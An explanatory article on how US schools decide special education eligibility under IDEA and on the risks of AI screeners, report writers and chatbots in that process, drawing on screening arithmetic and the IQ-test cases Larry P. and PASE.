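# Risks of AI-assisted classification in special education eligibility decisions

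## How does a school decide that a child needs special education?

Special education is teaching, along with services such as speech therapy, that a public school tailors to a child's disability and provides for free. In the United States, a child gets it only after a group that includes the child's parents decides that the child is eligible. The group must find that the child has a type of disability listed in the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the successor to a 1975 statute, and needs special education because of it. Companies now sell schools artificial intelligence (AI) tools for several steps leading to this decision. Some screen young children for reading trouble, some score recordings of children's speech, and some draft evaluation reports or suggest what a report should conclude. An error by one of these tools can help give a child the wrong label or keep a child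 from services that the law promises. How much harm follows depends on where in the process the error occurs and who can notice it.

The Advocacy Institute, in *Number of IDEA-eligible Students Increases 3 Percent in 2024; Tops 8 Million*, counted 8,194,424 people aged 3 to 21 who qualified for special education in 2024, about 604,000 of them not yet in kindergarten. The number in 1976 was 3.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *2025 Annual Report to Congress on the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act* (2025), and the share of public school students served rose from 8.3% in 1976–77 to over 15% in 2022–23. The number has kept growing while total enrolment slips. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported a rise of 12.6% between 2019 and 2024 and listed the spread of universal screeners, short tests that a school gives to every child, among the likely causes.

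### From the search to the plan

The process begins with a duty called Child Find. Under the federal regulations for IDEA, published online in the eCFR, each state must have policies to identify, locate and evaluate all children with disabilities who need special education, even when no parent has asked. This duty covers homeless children, migrant children, children in private schools, and children who move up a grade every year without trouble, so a school cannot treat passing grades as proof that a child doesn't qualify.

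One common way to look for such children is screening, a short check that a school gives to all or many pupils to find those who may need a closer look. An evaluation is the full individual assessment on which an eligibility decision rests. A school needs a parent's informed consent before an initial evaluation but generally not before screening. Under section 300.302 of the regulations, in the eCFR's *Evaluations and Reevaluations*, screening by a teacher or specialist "to determine appropriate instructional strategies for curriculum implementation" does not count as an evaluation for eligibility, so the consent rules for evaluations do not apply. Under section 300.300, a school also does not need consent for a test it gives to all children, unless it asks every parent for consent. A school can therefore give a ten-minute reading check to the whole first grade without signatures, but if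 it gives the same check to one child to find out whether that child has a disability, it has started an evaluation and must get consent first.

Either a parent or the school district can request an initial evaluation. If the district agrees to evaluate the child, it must ask for the parent's consent. If the parent refuses, the district may pursue the evaluation through mediation or a hearing, but it does not have to. Once the parent consents, the district has 60 days to complete the evaluation, unless the state has set a different deadline.

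Evaluators must use a variety of tools and include information from the parents. They must assess every area related to the suspected disability, which may include hearing, vision, emotional state and motor skills as well as reading. They must test the child in the child's native language unless that is clearly not feasible. They may not use any single measure as the sole criterion for finding a disability. This is one of several testing standards with a history in litigation over IQ tests. Evaluators can also use existing school data, such as classroom test results and teachers' observations, and reviewing these data does not require parental consent.

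A group of qualified professionals and the parent then decide whether the child has a listed disability and whether the child needs special education because of it. A child can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a girl who uses a wheelchair and needs only physical therapy is normally not a "child with a disability" under the federal definition, unless her state counts that therapy as special education. The group must also find a child ineligible if the deciding factor is poor teaching in reading or maths, or limited English. The district gives the parent a free copy of the evaluation report and the paperwork for the decision.

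If a child qualifies, the school and parents write an individualized education program (IEP), a binding plan of services. The parent must consent to services separately from the evaluation. The district can go to a hearing to overcome a parent's refusal of an evaluation, but not a refusal of services. The parent can also withdraw consent to services in writing at any time.

### Thirteen categories, and how firm each one is

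The eCFR's *Subpart A—General* defines 13 disabilities: autism, deaf-blindness, deafness, emotional disturbance, hearing impairment, intellectual disability, multiple disabilities, orthopedic impairment, other health impairment (which includes attention deficit disorders), specific learning disability, speech or language impairment, traumatic brain injury and visual impairment. States may add "developmental delay" for children aged three to nine or some part of that range. According to Disability Scoop's *Special Ed Enrollment Tops 8 Million Nationwide* (2026), a third of school-age students in special education in 2024 were classified with specific learning disability, about 17% with speech or language impairment, 16% with other health impairment, nearly 15% with autism and 5.5% with intellectual disability.

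Some of these categories start from a physical finding. An audiologist can measure a hearing loss, and a second audiologist who tests the same child will usually get much the same result. The same goes for blindness or an amputation. Emotional disturbance has no such measurement. To qualify, a child must show at least one of five characteristics "over a long period of time and to a marked degree", and one of the five is inappropriate behavior or feelings under normal circumstances. Evaluators have to decide what counts as normal and what counts as a marked degree. They also have to distinguish emotionally disturbed children from those who are merely "socially maladjusted", whom the definition excludes.

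Deciding whether a deaf child is eligible also takes judgment, though less than deciding whether a child is eligible because of emotional disturbance. Ten of the 13 disability definitions, including deafness, require that the impairment adversely affect the child's educational performance, and the child must also need special education. But a deaf child's team starts with a fact that nobody disputes, which a team considering emotional disturbance usually lacks.

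Specific learning disability, the largest category, is among those that depend most on judgement. The regulations define it as a disorder in the mental processes involved in understanding or using language, which may appear as trouble with reading, writing, spelling or arithmetic, and they give dyslexia as an example. They exclude learning problems that result primarily from other causes, including environmental, cultural or economic disadvantage. The team does not observe the disorder directly, and a child with dyslexia can have the same reading score as a child who changed schools four times in two years. When a child reads badly, the team must therefore decide which of several possible reasons is the main one.

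### Three ways to identify a learning disability

Under the eCFR's *Determining the existence of a specific learning disability*, the team must find that the child falls short of age or grade standards in at least one of eight areas, such as reading fluency or mathematics calculation, despite suitable teaching. It must also rule out the excluded causes. Between those two steps, the team makes the finding that is supposed to separate a learning disability from low achievement alone. Schools can make this finding in three ways.

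The oldest method of identifying a learning disability is the ability-achievement discrepancy. A psychologist gives the child an IQ test and an achievement test, and a large enough gap between the scores counts as a sign of one. Suppose a state requires a gap of 22 points, and two eight-year-olds both score 75 on a reading test whose average is 100. The child with an IQ of 100 has a gap of 25 and meets the criterion. The child with an IQ of 90 has a gap of 15 and does not, although both read equally badly. The method also tends to identify children late, because a six-year-old has had little time to fall far behind.

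Response to intervention uses a record of progress instead of the gap between ability and achievement. The school gives a struggling child research-based teaching, often in a small group, and repeatedly measures the child's skills, for instance as words read correctly per minute. A child who still does not make sufficient progress meets this criterion. The result depends on how good the teaching was and on what the school counts as sufficient progress. Schools may also be tempted to try another round of intervention before evaluating a child. In the memo *A Response to Intervention (RTI) Process Cannot Be Used to Delay-Deny*, Musgrove (2011), then head of the federal Office of Special Education Programs, told state directors that schools may not use the process to delay or deny an evaluation.

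The third method looks for a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across cognitive and achievement tests. An evaluator might find that a child reasons and remembers well but has trouble hearing the separate sounds in words and reading single words. The evaluator might then conclude that the trouble with sounds explains the trouble with reading. Under the regulation, the team decides whether a pattern is relevant, and there is no numerical cutoff.

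States choose among these methods within limits set by the 2006 regulations, which Parent Center Hub reprints for families in *Subpart D—Evaluations, Eligibility Determinations, Individualized Education Programs, and Educational Placements*. A state must not require a severe discrepancy, must permit response to intervention, and may permit other research-based procedures. States can therefore still allow the discrepancy method, and many psychologists still use it. As a result, a child who moves to another state may no longer be classified as having a learning disability, even though the child's reading has not changed.

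Teams and psychologists using the same method still vary in their decisions. *The Special Education Assessment Conundrum* (Kozleski, 2026), a Stanford paper on California's system, cites recent experiments suggesting that eligibility decisions can be unstable and sometimes depart from the academic and behavioral evidence in the file. Kozleski also points to ordinary causes, such as rushed timelines, tight budgets, and tests that don't account for a child's language or background. Learning disabilities are still real, but these problems make a school's decision weaker evidence about a child than a hearing test would be.

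### What a wrong answer costs

A child wrongly found eligible receives services for a disability the child does not have. These services can take the child out of the ordinary classroom. Nearly a third of students in special education spend less than 80% of the day in mainstream classes, according to Disability Scoop. The services may also address the wrong problem, as when a pupil who mainly needs to learn English gets remedial reading for a supposed learning disability. They also take up staff time that other children need.

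A child with a disability who is wrongly found ineligible stays in an ordinary class without the help that IDEA promises. The best evidence of this harm comes from Texas, which for years held its districts to a target of 8.5% of enrolment in special education, until the federal Education Department found the target illegal. Kozleski describes an analysis by Ballis and Heath in which students who lost services under that policy became less likely to finish high school. Most of the harm fell on students who had spent most of their day in general education, presumably the milder cases on which teams are most likely to disagree. The analysis does not directly measure what happens to children who are turned down at their first evaluation and never receive services, but the effect is probably in the same direction.

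The two errors also differ in how likely anyone is to correct them. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a school must reevaluate an eligible child at least every three years unless it and the parent agree that there is no need, and the parent of a wrongly identified child can refuse services. A child found ineligible has no scheduled reevaluation. Child Find still applies to that child, but correction depends on someone suspecting a disability again or the parents contesting the decision.

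### Counting a screener's mistakes

For most children, the process begins with a screener, and the arithmetic of screening is easy to get wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 children have a reading disability, a base rate of 10%. The screener gives each child a score, and the school flags everyone on the wrong side of a chosen line, the cut score. Suppose this flags 80% of the children who have the disability (the screener's sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the other children unflagged (its specificity). The school then flags 80 children who have the disability and 135 who don't. It misses 20 who have the disability and correctly leaves 765 unflagged.

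| | Has a reading disability | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The screener finds 80 children, misses 20 and wrongly flags 135. Of the 215 flagged children, 80 have the disability, which is 37%. This last figure is the positive predictive value, and it answers the question that a parent or teacher holding a flag actually has. People often expect it to be close to the sensitivity. It is lower here because the 900 children without the disability are so numerous that even a 15% error rate among them yields more flags than the 100 children with it can supply. In symbols:

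positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.135), or 0.37.

The screener is useful for deciding which children to evaluate, even with a positive predictive value of 37%. A flagged child is almost four times as likely to have a reading disability as a child picked at random, and only 20 of the 785 unflagged children, about 2.5%, have one. But a school that treated the flag as a finding of disability would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of flagged children. False positives also add to evaluation costs. Texas now pays its schools $1,000 for each initial evaluation, according to K-12 Dive. At that rate, evaluating all 215 flagged children would cost a state $215,000, including $135,000 for children without the disability.

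A flag's positive predictive value depends on the base rate, even when the tool stays the same. If only 5% of the children had a reading disability, the positive predictive value would fall to 22%. If the school screened only pupils whose teachers were already worried, and 30% of them had a reading disability, it would rise to 70%. A vendor's figure from one population can therefore mislead a school with a different one.

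Overall accuracy, the share of children a tool sorts correctly, is also misleading. The screener in the example sorts 845 of 1,000 children correctly, or 84.5%, but a screener that never flagged anyone would sort 900 correctly.

Moving the cut score trades one error for the other. Suppose the school loosens it, so that sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity drops to 70%. The screener now misses 10 children instead of 20, and wrongly flags 270 instead of 135. Finding ten more children is probably worth 135 more false alarms if a flag leads to a few weeks of extra reading practice. The tradeoff is less clear if each flag puts a family through a full evaluation, and a school that is short of psychologists may then delay evaluating the children the screener correctly flagged.

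All of these figures depend on knowing which 100 children have the disability. The independent judgement that settles this is called the reference standard, and for a learning disability it comes from the same kind of professional judgement that varies from team to team. Suppose the people checking the screener use schools' past eligibility decisions as the reference standard, and the teams had wrongly turned down 20 of the children whom the screener flagged. Those 20 would count as false alarms in the table, making the screener look worse than it is. If the screener instead made the same mistakes as the teams, it would look better than it is.

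## Where do AI tools enter the decision?

AI tools can affect an eligibility decision months before the team meets, and some affect it far more than others. Some only summarize documents that a psychologist could read in full. Others score a child's reading, flag children for a closer look, draft the evaluation report or propose a disability category. Researchers have also asked a chatbot whether a child qualifies.

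### Summarising the file

A school psychologist evaluating a ten-year-old may have to read years of report cards, test results and teachers' notes. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can turn pasted text into a one-page summary, and a speech-to-text program can turn an interview into notes. Respondents to *Adoption and Ethics of AI in School Psychology*, a survey of 140 Ohio school psychologists during the 2024–25 school year, used AI to summarise reports and to put technical language into plainer words. When psychologists use AI for these tasks while assessing a particular child, that use is part of the evaluation.

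A summary contains no score or finding, but it affects what the rest of the team reads. If it leaves out that a child attended four schools in two years, the team has one less reason to ask whether missed teaching explains the child's poor reading. Small differences in wording matter too. Georgetown Law (2025) gave an IEP generator from MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, two descriptions of a student with autism that differed only in gender. The boy's summary mentioned strengths in technology and science, and the girl's did not. One pair of outputs can't establish a pattern, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, but the difference did appear in a task that looks clerical.

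### Scoring a child's reading

Some districts have begun using AI in assessment, and *Short on Resources, Special Educators are using AI* (King, 2026) describes speech-scored reading tests as one such use. In these tests, a program records a child reading aloud, converts the speech to text and compares it with the passage on the screen. It can then count, for example, the words read correctly per minute. *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* (Casap) recounts that New Mexico adopted one such product, the literacy screener Amira, in 2025 and that state officials had to defend it before lawmakers in July 2026.

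Small scoring errors matter most near the cut score. Suppose a school flags every first-grader who reads fewer than 50 words correctly per minute. A boy who reads 54 correctly would score 49 and be flagged if the program misrecognized five of them. King warns that some speech recognition systems perform poorly with classroom noise, overlapping voices and speech differences caused by a disability. Some of the children a school most needs to find may therefore be the hardest for the software to score accurately.

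When a school gives such a test to a whole grade, it is screening. Software can also score tests within a full evaluation. Scholar, a Florida company, is starting a remote psychology practice where AI helps score assessments and draft reports, according to Tampa Bay Business and Wealth's *Tampa company bets AI can speed special education evaluations*. A scoring error in a full evaluation directly becomes part of the evidence for the eligibility decision. But a psychologist who has just tested the child is more likely to notice an odd score than a teacher who receives a list of thirty scores.

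### Flagging a child as at risk

Some screeners use signals that a teacher cannot easily observe. Lexplore has a child read on a laptop for about five minutes while the webcam records the child's eye movements. Struggling readers' eyes tend to pause longer on words. Lexplore's models turn the recording into a reading level, which the software combines with the child's answers to comprehension questions. The company advertises more than a million assessments and use in 800 schools.

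Karolinska Innovations' *Tracking the risk for dyslexia in children* (2020) reported that the technology had screened some 40,000 children and picked out about 10% as needing specialist teaching. A program that chose a tenth of pupils at random would produce the same percentage, so the figure is not evidence of accuracy.

*Identifying reading disabilities through eye movements* (2026) compared 12 American pupils in grades one to three who had reading disabilities with 17 who did not. The groups differed significantly in how long their eyes paused and in the share of reading time spent on pauses. The researchers did not test whether Lexplore's models sort individual children correctly, so the study provides no sensitivity or specificity. Two groups can differ on average even when many of their members overlap. The study also used a dedicated eye tracker, so even its group differences may not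 carry over to a school laptop's webcam.

Lexplore describes its result as a reading level and "not a diagnosis". It also warns that the result does not show whether a child struggles because of vision, hearing, attention or language background. An eligibility team has to consider several of these causes before it can find that a child has a learning disability, so the team still has most of its work to do after a child is flagged.

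Risk models apply machine learning to records that schools already hold, without testing the child. The program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. In *Using Data from Schools and Child Welfare Agencies*, Bruch, Cattell and colleagues built such models to predict near-term problems. The models predicted low grades, failed courses and low state test scores in grades 3 to 8 better than they predicted chronic absence or suspension. None of these outcomes is a disability. A pupil may fail a course because of dyslexia or a parent's illness, and the model's flag would look the same in either case.

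A disability label can also become an input to a risk model. *Identifying Early Help Referrals For Local Authorities With Machine Learning* (2023) describes an English model for finding children whose families may need support from the local council. Its inputs include the special-needs codes that schools recorded in the previous term, including those for autism and for speech and language needs. A wrong label can therefore affect predictions in a service that did not assign it.

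A risk model works like a screener, but the family is less likely to know about it. A child may mention a reading test at home but would not see a calculation run on stored records, and the school does not have to send home a consent form for it.

A screening tool's two kinds of error affect the decision differently. When the tool wrongly flags a child, teachers and perhaps psychologists look again and can correct the mistake. But if it misses a quiet child whom nobody else suspects of having a disability, there may be no evaluation or meeting. The screener's cut score then affects that child more than any written report.

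### Drafting the evaluation report

Publishers now sell AI report writers to school psychologists. One example is PAR's *AI Report Writer*. The psychologist imports scores from PAR's own tests and can upload results from other publishers' tests, such as the WISC-V, a widely used intelligence test for children. The software removes identifying details, shows the psychologist the extracted scores to confirm, and then writes a structured draft. PAR says a draft takes 10 to 15 minutes and saves one to three hours per evaluation. The psychologist can edit any part of the draft or have the software rewrite it.

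PAR says that the product is not a diagnostic tool and that psychologists should avoid it in high-risk cases. It also lists "IDEA eligibility" among the purposes of the school version. Drafting is hard to separate from concluding here, because a draft has to order the scores and explain how they fit together. A draft that opens with weak phonics scores and mentions the child's absences in its last paragraph already favors a finding of learning disability, even if the psychologist writes the final sentence.

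Other psychologists use AI for parts of a report. Farmer and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Psychoeducational Assessment*, surveyed 100 school psychologists who used AI at work, 45 of whom used it for reports. Of these, 69% used it to rewrite sections for clarity and 67% to generate recommendations, while far fewer used it for interpretation or diagnosis. None relied on it for a whole report, and 94% edited the output before using it, but a psychologist can edit a paragraph without noticing that its conclusion is wrong.

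The recommendations about what the school should do for the child deserve more attention than the rewriting. They can influence whether the team thinks the child needs special education, which is half of the eligibility question.

### Suggesting a category

The clearest example of software that suggests a category comes from medicine. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized an autism diagnosis aid made by Cognoa and later sold as Canvas Dx. It is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose development worries a parent or clinician. A caregiver and a clinician each complete a questionnaire, and analysts complete a third after watching short home videos. An algorithm trained on thousands of earlier cases combines the answers and returns a positive, negative or indeterminate result. The FDA says clinicians should use it alongside the patient's history and other clinical evidence,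 not on its own.

Canvas Dx is neither a school screening nor an IDEA evaluation, so parents can bring a diagnosis made with its help to the school, but the team must still make its own eligibility decision. The "indeterminate" result is a useful safeguard because the software makes no suggestion when the answers do not clearly point either way.

General chatbots have no such fixed rule, and some school psychologists already consult them or similar tools at this stage. According to a psychology ethics blog's summary of a study by Farmer and colleagues, some practitioners use AI to help with diagnostic and eligibility decisions, and no empirical research has validated these uses. This help is part of the evaluation even if no one records it. King sees some promise in machine learning for autism and learning disabilities, where histories are often incomplete and symptoms vary. He reports that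 current AI can make predictions from data that some districts probably already have. However, the models learn from past identifications, including mistaken ones.

### Deciding

PAR, Scholar and Lexplore all leave the final judgement to people, as IDEA requires, but a chatbot will give one if asked. *An SLP Without the Degree*, a study by undergraduate researchers at Binghamton University (Gleeson, Gozan-Keck and Kazi, 2026), looked for demographic bias in ChatGPT's decisions about which school-age children should get speech services from a speech-language pathologist (SLP).

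In schools, software is more likely to end up deciding eligibility by default. A psychologist with an overdue caseload might accept a suggested category, which the report then presents as the psychologist's own finding. A team with half an hour for the meeting might adopt that finding and sign the paperwork.

### How many people use them

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology. It found that 57% of 275 licensed special education teachers used AI for IEPs or 504 plans in 2024–25, up from 39% a year earlier. A 504 plan sets out accommodations under a separate disability rights law, often for pupils who don't need special education. About 30% of the teachers used AI to summarise plans, 28% to choose accommodations and 15% to write plans in full.

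Part of the rise may come from a change in the survey question, which first asked about generative AI platforms and later about AI in general. However, James Basham, a special education professor at the University of Kansas, suspects the true figure is higher than 57%, according to Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs*.

The survey is also a poor guide to eligibility decisions, which come before the IEP. Its respondents taught grades 6 to 12, as K-12 Dive notes, well past the early years when schools screen for reading problems.

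Surveys of school psychologists offer more direct evidence. In the Ohio survey, 80% had used AI in the previous six months, and nearly 40% used it weekly or daily. More than 85% did not obtain informed consent for its use, so many parents who agreed to an evaluation probably did not know AI was involved. The respondents belonged to a professional association, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. A national survey of 199 school psychologists, *How are school psychologists using artificial intelligence in 2024?* (2026), found more hesitation, and many respondents worried about privacy, bias and the lack of clear guidelines. These surveys count users and tasks but do not measure how often an AI suggestion changed a team's decision, which would matter most here.

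### The case for using them

Schools have good reasons to want help. Staff shortages are pervasive in special education, according to King, and many districts struggle to hire qualified people. Scholar's chief executive, Ed Buckley, says families often wait nearly a whole school year for an evaluation and services. A second grader who needs help with reading may go without it for most of the year.

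Psychologists who used AI for reports told Farmer and colleagues that they saved an average of 6.3 hours a week, about twice as much as those who used it for other tasks. One special education teacher told Edutopia that a solid IEP used to take four to six hours and that AI had cut the time by more than half. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reported a similar saving across a district.

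Vendors hope for more than these figures support. Buckley wants to triple the number of evaluations that psychologists can complete. Without extra hours, each evaluation would have to take a third of the time it takes now. Saving the one to three hours that PAR advertises would be enough only if an evaluation now took between one and a half and four and a half hours, and a full evaluation usually takes longer. To save the remaining time, psychologists would have to spend less of it on the testing, observation and interviews that make the report useful.

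AI tools may also save time without making psychologists' workloads feel lighter. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Use on School Psychologists' Job Satisfaction*, Althauser (2026) surveyed 108 practitioners in Ohio and found no relationship between AI use and perceived workload. Those who used AI more were less satisfied with their jobs. Unhappy psychologists may be turning to AI, or districts may be filling the saved hours with more cases. Children would still benefit if those extra cases were overdue evaluations.

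The fair comparison for AI tools is current school practice, which is often poor. King points out that most districts already write IEPs with software that offers stock phrases, and a chatbot with good notes about a child could produce something more individual. But King also notes that nobody has evaluated AI tools at scale, so any improvement on current practice is still a guess.

Earlier detection is a separate benefit. Casap argues that blanket bans on classroom AI would deprive children of early help with reading, and a five-minute test that any teacher can give makes it easier to check every child. But faster screening sends more children to the same number of psychologists. A district that buys a screener without adding evaluators, or without offering flagged children extra reading help while they wait, may find more children who need help and make all of them wait longer.

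## What rules did the lawsuits over IQ tests leave behind?

Schools used IQ tests, given by psychologists, to help decide which children went into special classes, and parents sued over the tests. The judges had to answer questions that AI tools now raise again, such as who must prove that a score means what the school takes it to mean.

In *Diana v. State Board of Education* (1970), families of Spanish-speaking children in California sued over the use of English IQ tests to place the children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded" (EMR), then the official term for what schools would now call a mild intellectual disability. California settled, and a federal court approved the terms in June 1973, so no judge ruled on the tests. The error was still fairly plain, because a child who doesn't understand a question will probably get it wrong, however well she reasons.

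### Larry P. and the evidence from outcomes

The next case was harder because the children spoke English. Black pupils in San Francisco sued in 1971, arguing that IQ tests were culturally biased and had put them in EMR classes by mistake. The judge ruled for the children in *Larry P. v. Riles* (Peckham, 1979).

He first considered who was enrolled in the classes. Black children made up about 10% of California's pupils and 25% of EMR enrolment. The classes taught social and job skills more than academic subjects, and in Riverside fewer than 20% of the children placed in them returned to ordinary classes. The state suggested that mild retardation was more common among Black children. A statistician testified that even if the condition were 50% more common among them, a color-blind process would produce such enrolments less than once in 100,000 times.

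The tests alone could produce much of this gap. Black children scored about 15 points lower than white children on average, and from 1970 state law set the EMR cut score at about 70. About 2% of all children scored below that, compared with about 15% of Black children. The state replied that psychologists also considered a child's history and everyday behavior. But in a sample of 47 San Francisco files, 46 contained an IQ score and only 23 contained a request for information about everyday behavior.

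Peckham then required the state to prove that the tests had been validated, meaning shown to be suited to identifying Black children who belonged in EMR classes, and the state could not. The publishers had first standardized the tests on white children. They later added Black children to the samples but changed few questions, and Peckham held that this did not remove any existing bias. In one of the few studies that compared IQ scores with later grades, the correlation was 0.46 for white children and 0.20 for Black children. Squaring those figures shows that the scores accounted for about 21% of the variation in grades among white children and 4% among Black children.

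The way California had chosen its tests in 1969 also counted against the state. An official who was not a testing expert compiled the approved list mainly from the tests districts already used most. The State Board of Education adopted the list assuming that experts had checked the tests for cultural bias, but nobody had.

Peckham barred the state from using standardized intelligence tests to identify Black children as EMR or place them in EMR classes without the court's approval. To get approval, the board would have to submit average scores and validation data separately for Black and white children, and hold public hearings. He said he was not ruling finally on the tests' scientific validity. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the injunction in 1984. It upheld the findings that the state had violated federal statutes by using unvalidated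 tests with unequal effects, but reversed the constitutional findings because the evidence did not prove that the state meant to discriminate. Since 2001 private plaintiffs have been unable to sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 over unequal effects alone, but the validation rule in special education law remains.

### PASE and the evidence from the questions

Nine months after Peckham's ruling, a federal judge in Chicago reached the opposite result in a case about much the same tests. Black children were again overrepresented, making up 62% of Chicago's pupils and 82% of those in the equivalent classes. But Grady (1980), in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon*, found none of the expert witnesses convincing enough to rely on. Only one of the parents' witnesses had tried to show bias in particular questions, and some of the lawyers admitted they had never read the tests.

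Grady therefore went through the three tests himself and included their questions in his opinion. Out of several hundred, he found nine that were biased or too suspect to use. One was about the color of rubies, a word a child might take for a girl's name. Another was about what a stomach does, and a witness had testified that many Black children answered "It growls" because they were often hungry. Grady concluded that so few questions would almost never change a placement. A child continues through a section of the test until several answers in a row are wrong, so one unfair question has little effect, and a good psychologist who hears that a stomach growls will ask what else it does.

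He also gave weight to the rest of the placement process. Among the examined children who scored 65 to 69, psychologists recommended 88% for the special classes, but only 56% were placed there. He took this as evidence that the score alone did not decide placement. He found that the poverty of many Black families explained the gap in scores better than biased questions did.

Each method leaves a good deal out. Unequal outcomes show that something in the process, or in children's lives before it, differs by race, but not which of the two. The weaker correlation for Black children is better evidence against the tests, though not conclusive. A defense witness pointed out that Black children's scores were less spread out, which lowers a correlation even when the test works equally well. Reading the questions can catch a suspect one, such as the one about rubies, but a question that looks neutral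 can still be harder for one group. Detecting that requires comparing the answers of children who have the same overall score. Grady noted that nobody had done an extensive study of how Black and white children compared on every question.

With so little evidence, the outcome depended heavily on who had to supply it. Peckham required the state to show that the tests worked for Black children, while Grady required the parents to show that they did not. If the vendor of an AI screener has published no error rates by race, a district with unequal results could not rely on the tool under Peckham's approach until someone produced those rates. Under Grady's approach, the district could keep using it until a family proved harm. Peckham's approach makes more sense for software because the vendor and the district hold the data, while a family usually has only one child's result.

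Grady's method also works poorly for AI. He could read a question and imagine a child answering it. When a speech recognizer mishears a child, the passage on the screen may be fair, and the cause lies in millions of numerical settings that no judge can interpret. Validation data broken down by group can still reveal the problem.

### After California barred the tests

California stopped using IQ tests for all EMR placements in January 1975, before the trial, so Peckham could compare placements before and after the change. In 20 districts that enrolled 80% of the state's Black pupils, the Black share of new EMR placements fell from 50% in 1973–74 to 46% in 1976–77, while Black children were about 27.5% of all pupils in those districts. An expert called the drop statistically significant. Peckham considered it consistent with the tests having contributed to the disparity, but not proof that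 they had.

The state and federal counts disagree about whether the Black share of EMR pupils statewide fell between 1973–74 and 1976–77. It rose from 24.6% to 25.4% by the state's count and fell from 26% to 17% by the federal count. The two counts also disagree about total enrolment. Multiplying each share by its own total shows that the number of Black children in EMR classes fell to similar levels, from about 7,300 to 4,900 by the state's count and from about 8,500 to 4,500 by the federal count. But enrolment had already been falling steeply since 1969, partly because the legislature lowered the cut score and ordered retesting in 1970, so the ban doesn't explain the whole decline.

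Barring the tests thus changed the racial mix of new placements only a little. Teachers still chose whom to refer, and psychologists still had to judge which struggling children were retarded. Peckham found that the replacement methods seemed less discriminatory but that nobody had validated them either. So besides the ban, he ordered yearly enrolment reports by race, correction plans from the most unequal districts and a new evaluation of every Black child then in the category. Hilliard, an expert witness for the children, stressed in *Conflicting Ideas on the Banning of Intelligence Tests* (1987) that Peckham had been troubled by the quality of special education as well as by the tests.

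In 1986, after the state had abolished EMR classes, Peckham extended the ban to Black children referred for any special education class. Some Black parents wanted their children tested, for instance to find out whether they had a learning disability, but the ban prevented it. The Los Angeles Times' *Mother Dismayed as Race, IQ Test Collide* described a white mother in Orange County whose second-grade daughter came under the ban because her father was African American and Native American. A group of parents sued in *Crawford v. Honig*. Peckham lifted the 1986 extension in 1992, having concluded that it took too little account of parents like these, and Education Week (1994) reported that an appeals court had unanimously agreed with that decision.

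The 1992 ruling left the 1979 order in place, and the state kept its own restrictions. According to Undivided's *What is the Larry P law?* (2025), a guide for parents, California schools still may not use IQ tests to develop a Black child's IEP. A practitioner quoted there thinks the rule has almost had the opposite of its intended effect, because psychologists now avoid cognitive testing of Black children altogether. That is one person's impression, but avoiding the tests does create a risk that a team with less evidence about a child may rely more on a teacher's opinion.

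A district that drops a biased AI tool should expect a similar result. The disparity may shrink, but referrals and professional judgement will still produce some of it, and the district will know how much only if it keeps measuring the disparity. Removing the tool for only one racial group does further harm, because those children lose whatever the tool did well.

### Six rules, applied to software

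Congress wrote three of the present rules into the 1975 statute while *Larry P.* was pending: a ban on using any single procedure as the sole criterion, a ban on racial or cultural discrimination, and a requirement to test children in their own language. Regulations added requirements that tests be valid and examiners be trained. The current versions are in sections 300.304 to 300.306 of the IDEA regulations. None of them mentions AI, but they apply to whatever a school uses to evaluate a child.

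**A school may not use any single measure as the sole criterion for eligibility.** Finding a child eligible from a reading test scored by speech recognition alone would break this rule, but giving the score too much weight might not. The Ohio School Boards Association describes a suit in which two pupils alleged that Salt Lake City placed children in separate classes based largely on IQ scores. A rule against relying largely on a score is much harder to enforce than one against relying solely on it. Risk models can also make one piece of evidence look like two, if the score draws on a child's grades and the team then reviews the same grades. Similarly, if a language model drafts the summary, the interpretation and the recommendations, one reading of the file can look like three sources in agreement.

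**Validity for the purpose.** In the California Department of Education's summary of the federal rules, assessments must be "valid and reliable for the purpose for which they are used". A speech-scored test may be a valid measure of how many words a child reads correctly per minute without being a valid test for a learning disability. A risk score that predicts failed courses is valid at most for that prediction. For software that writes reports, the relevant evidence would be how often its interpretations match those of specialists who examined the same children, not how much time it saves. Software also changes more often than a printed test, so evidence about last year's model may not hold for the version that a psychologist uses today.

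**Evaluations must not discriminate by race or culture.** The rule covers how a school selects its materials as well as how it administers them. A district that buys a reading tool because neighboring districts have it is choosing much as California chose its IQ tests in 1969. A vendor's claim that its training recordings include children of every background doesn't settle whether the tool is fair, since Peckham rejected a similar defense of the revised IQ tests. Grady read the 1975 statute as requiring only that the process as a whole be fair, with other evidence correcting a biased test. On that reading, human review could make up for a biased tool, provided that reviewers catch its errors. Part of his confidence came from the test manuals, which told examiners to ignore a child's grammar if the substance of an answer was right. A speech-scored test can't easily do this, because it scores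 how the child says the words.

**The child's own language.** This rule most directly addresses the problem in *Diana*. It calls for testing in the form of the language most likely to show what the child knows. A speech-scored test that works only in English can show how well a child who speaks Spanish at home reads English, but not whether the child has a reading disability. A translated version needs its own validation, because translation can make a passage easier or harder. A risk score that uses English test scores as inputs repeats the old error less visibly, even though nobody administers it to the child. The regulations have a parallel rule for children with impaired speech, whose results must reflect the skill being tested, so a child who stutters should not get a low reading score because of the stutter.

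**Trained people must give the tests and follow the producer's instructions.** A classroom teacher can start a speech-scored test with little training, but someone has to know when a recording is too noisy to score. No one administers a risk score, so the training that matters is in interpreting it. A psychologist who lets PAR's report writer choose a disability category goes against the company's warning that the software is not a diagnostic tool. A general chatbot may come with no instructions for evaluating children, so a school would have little to point to if a parent asked how it was supposed to be used.

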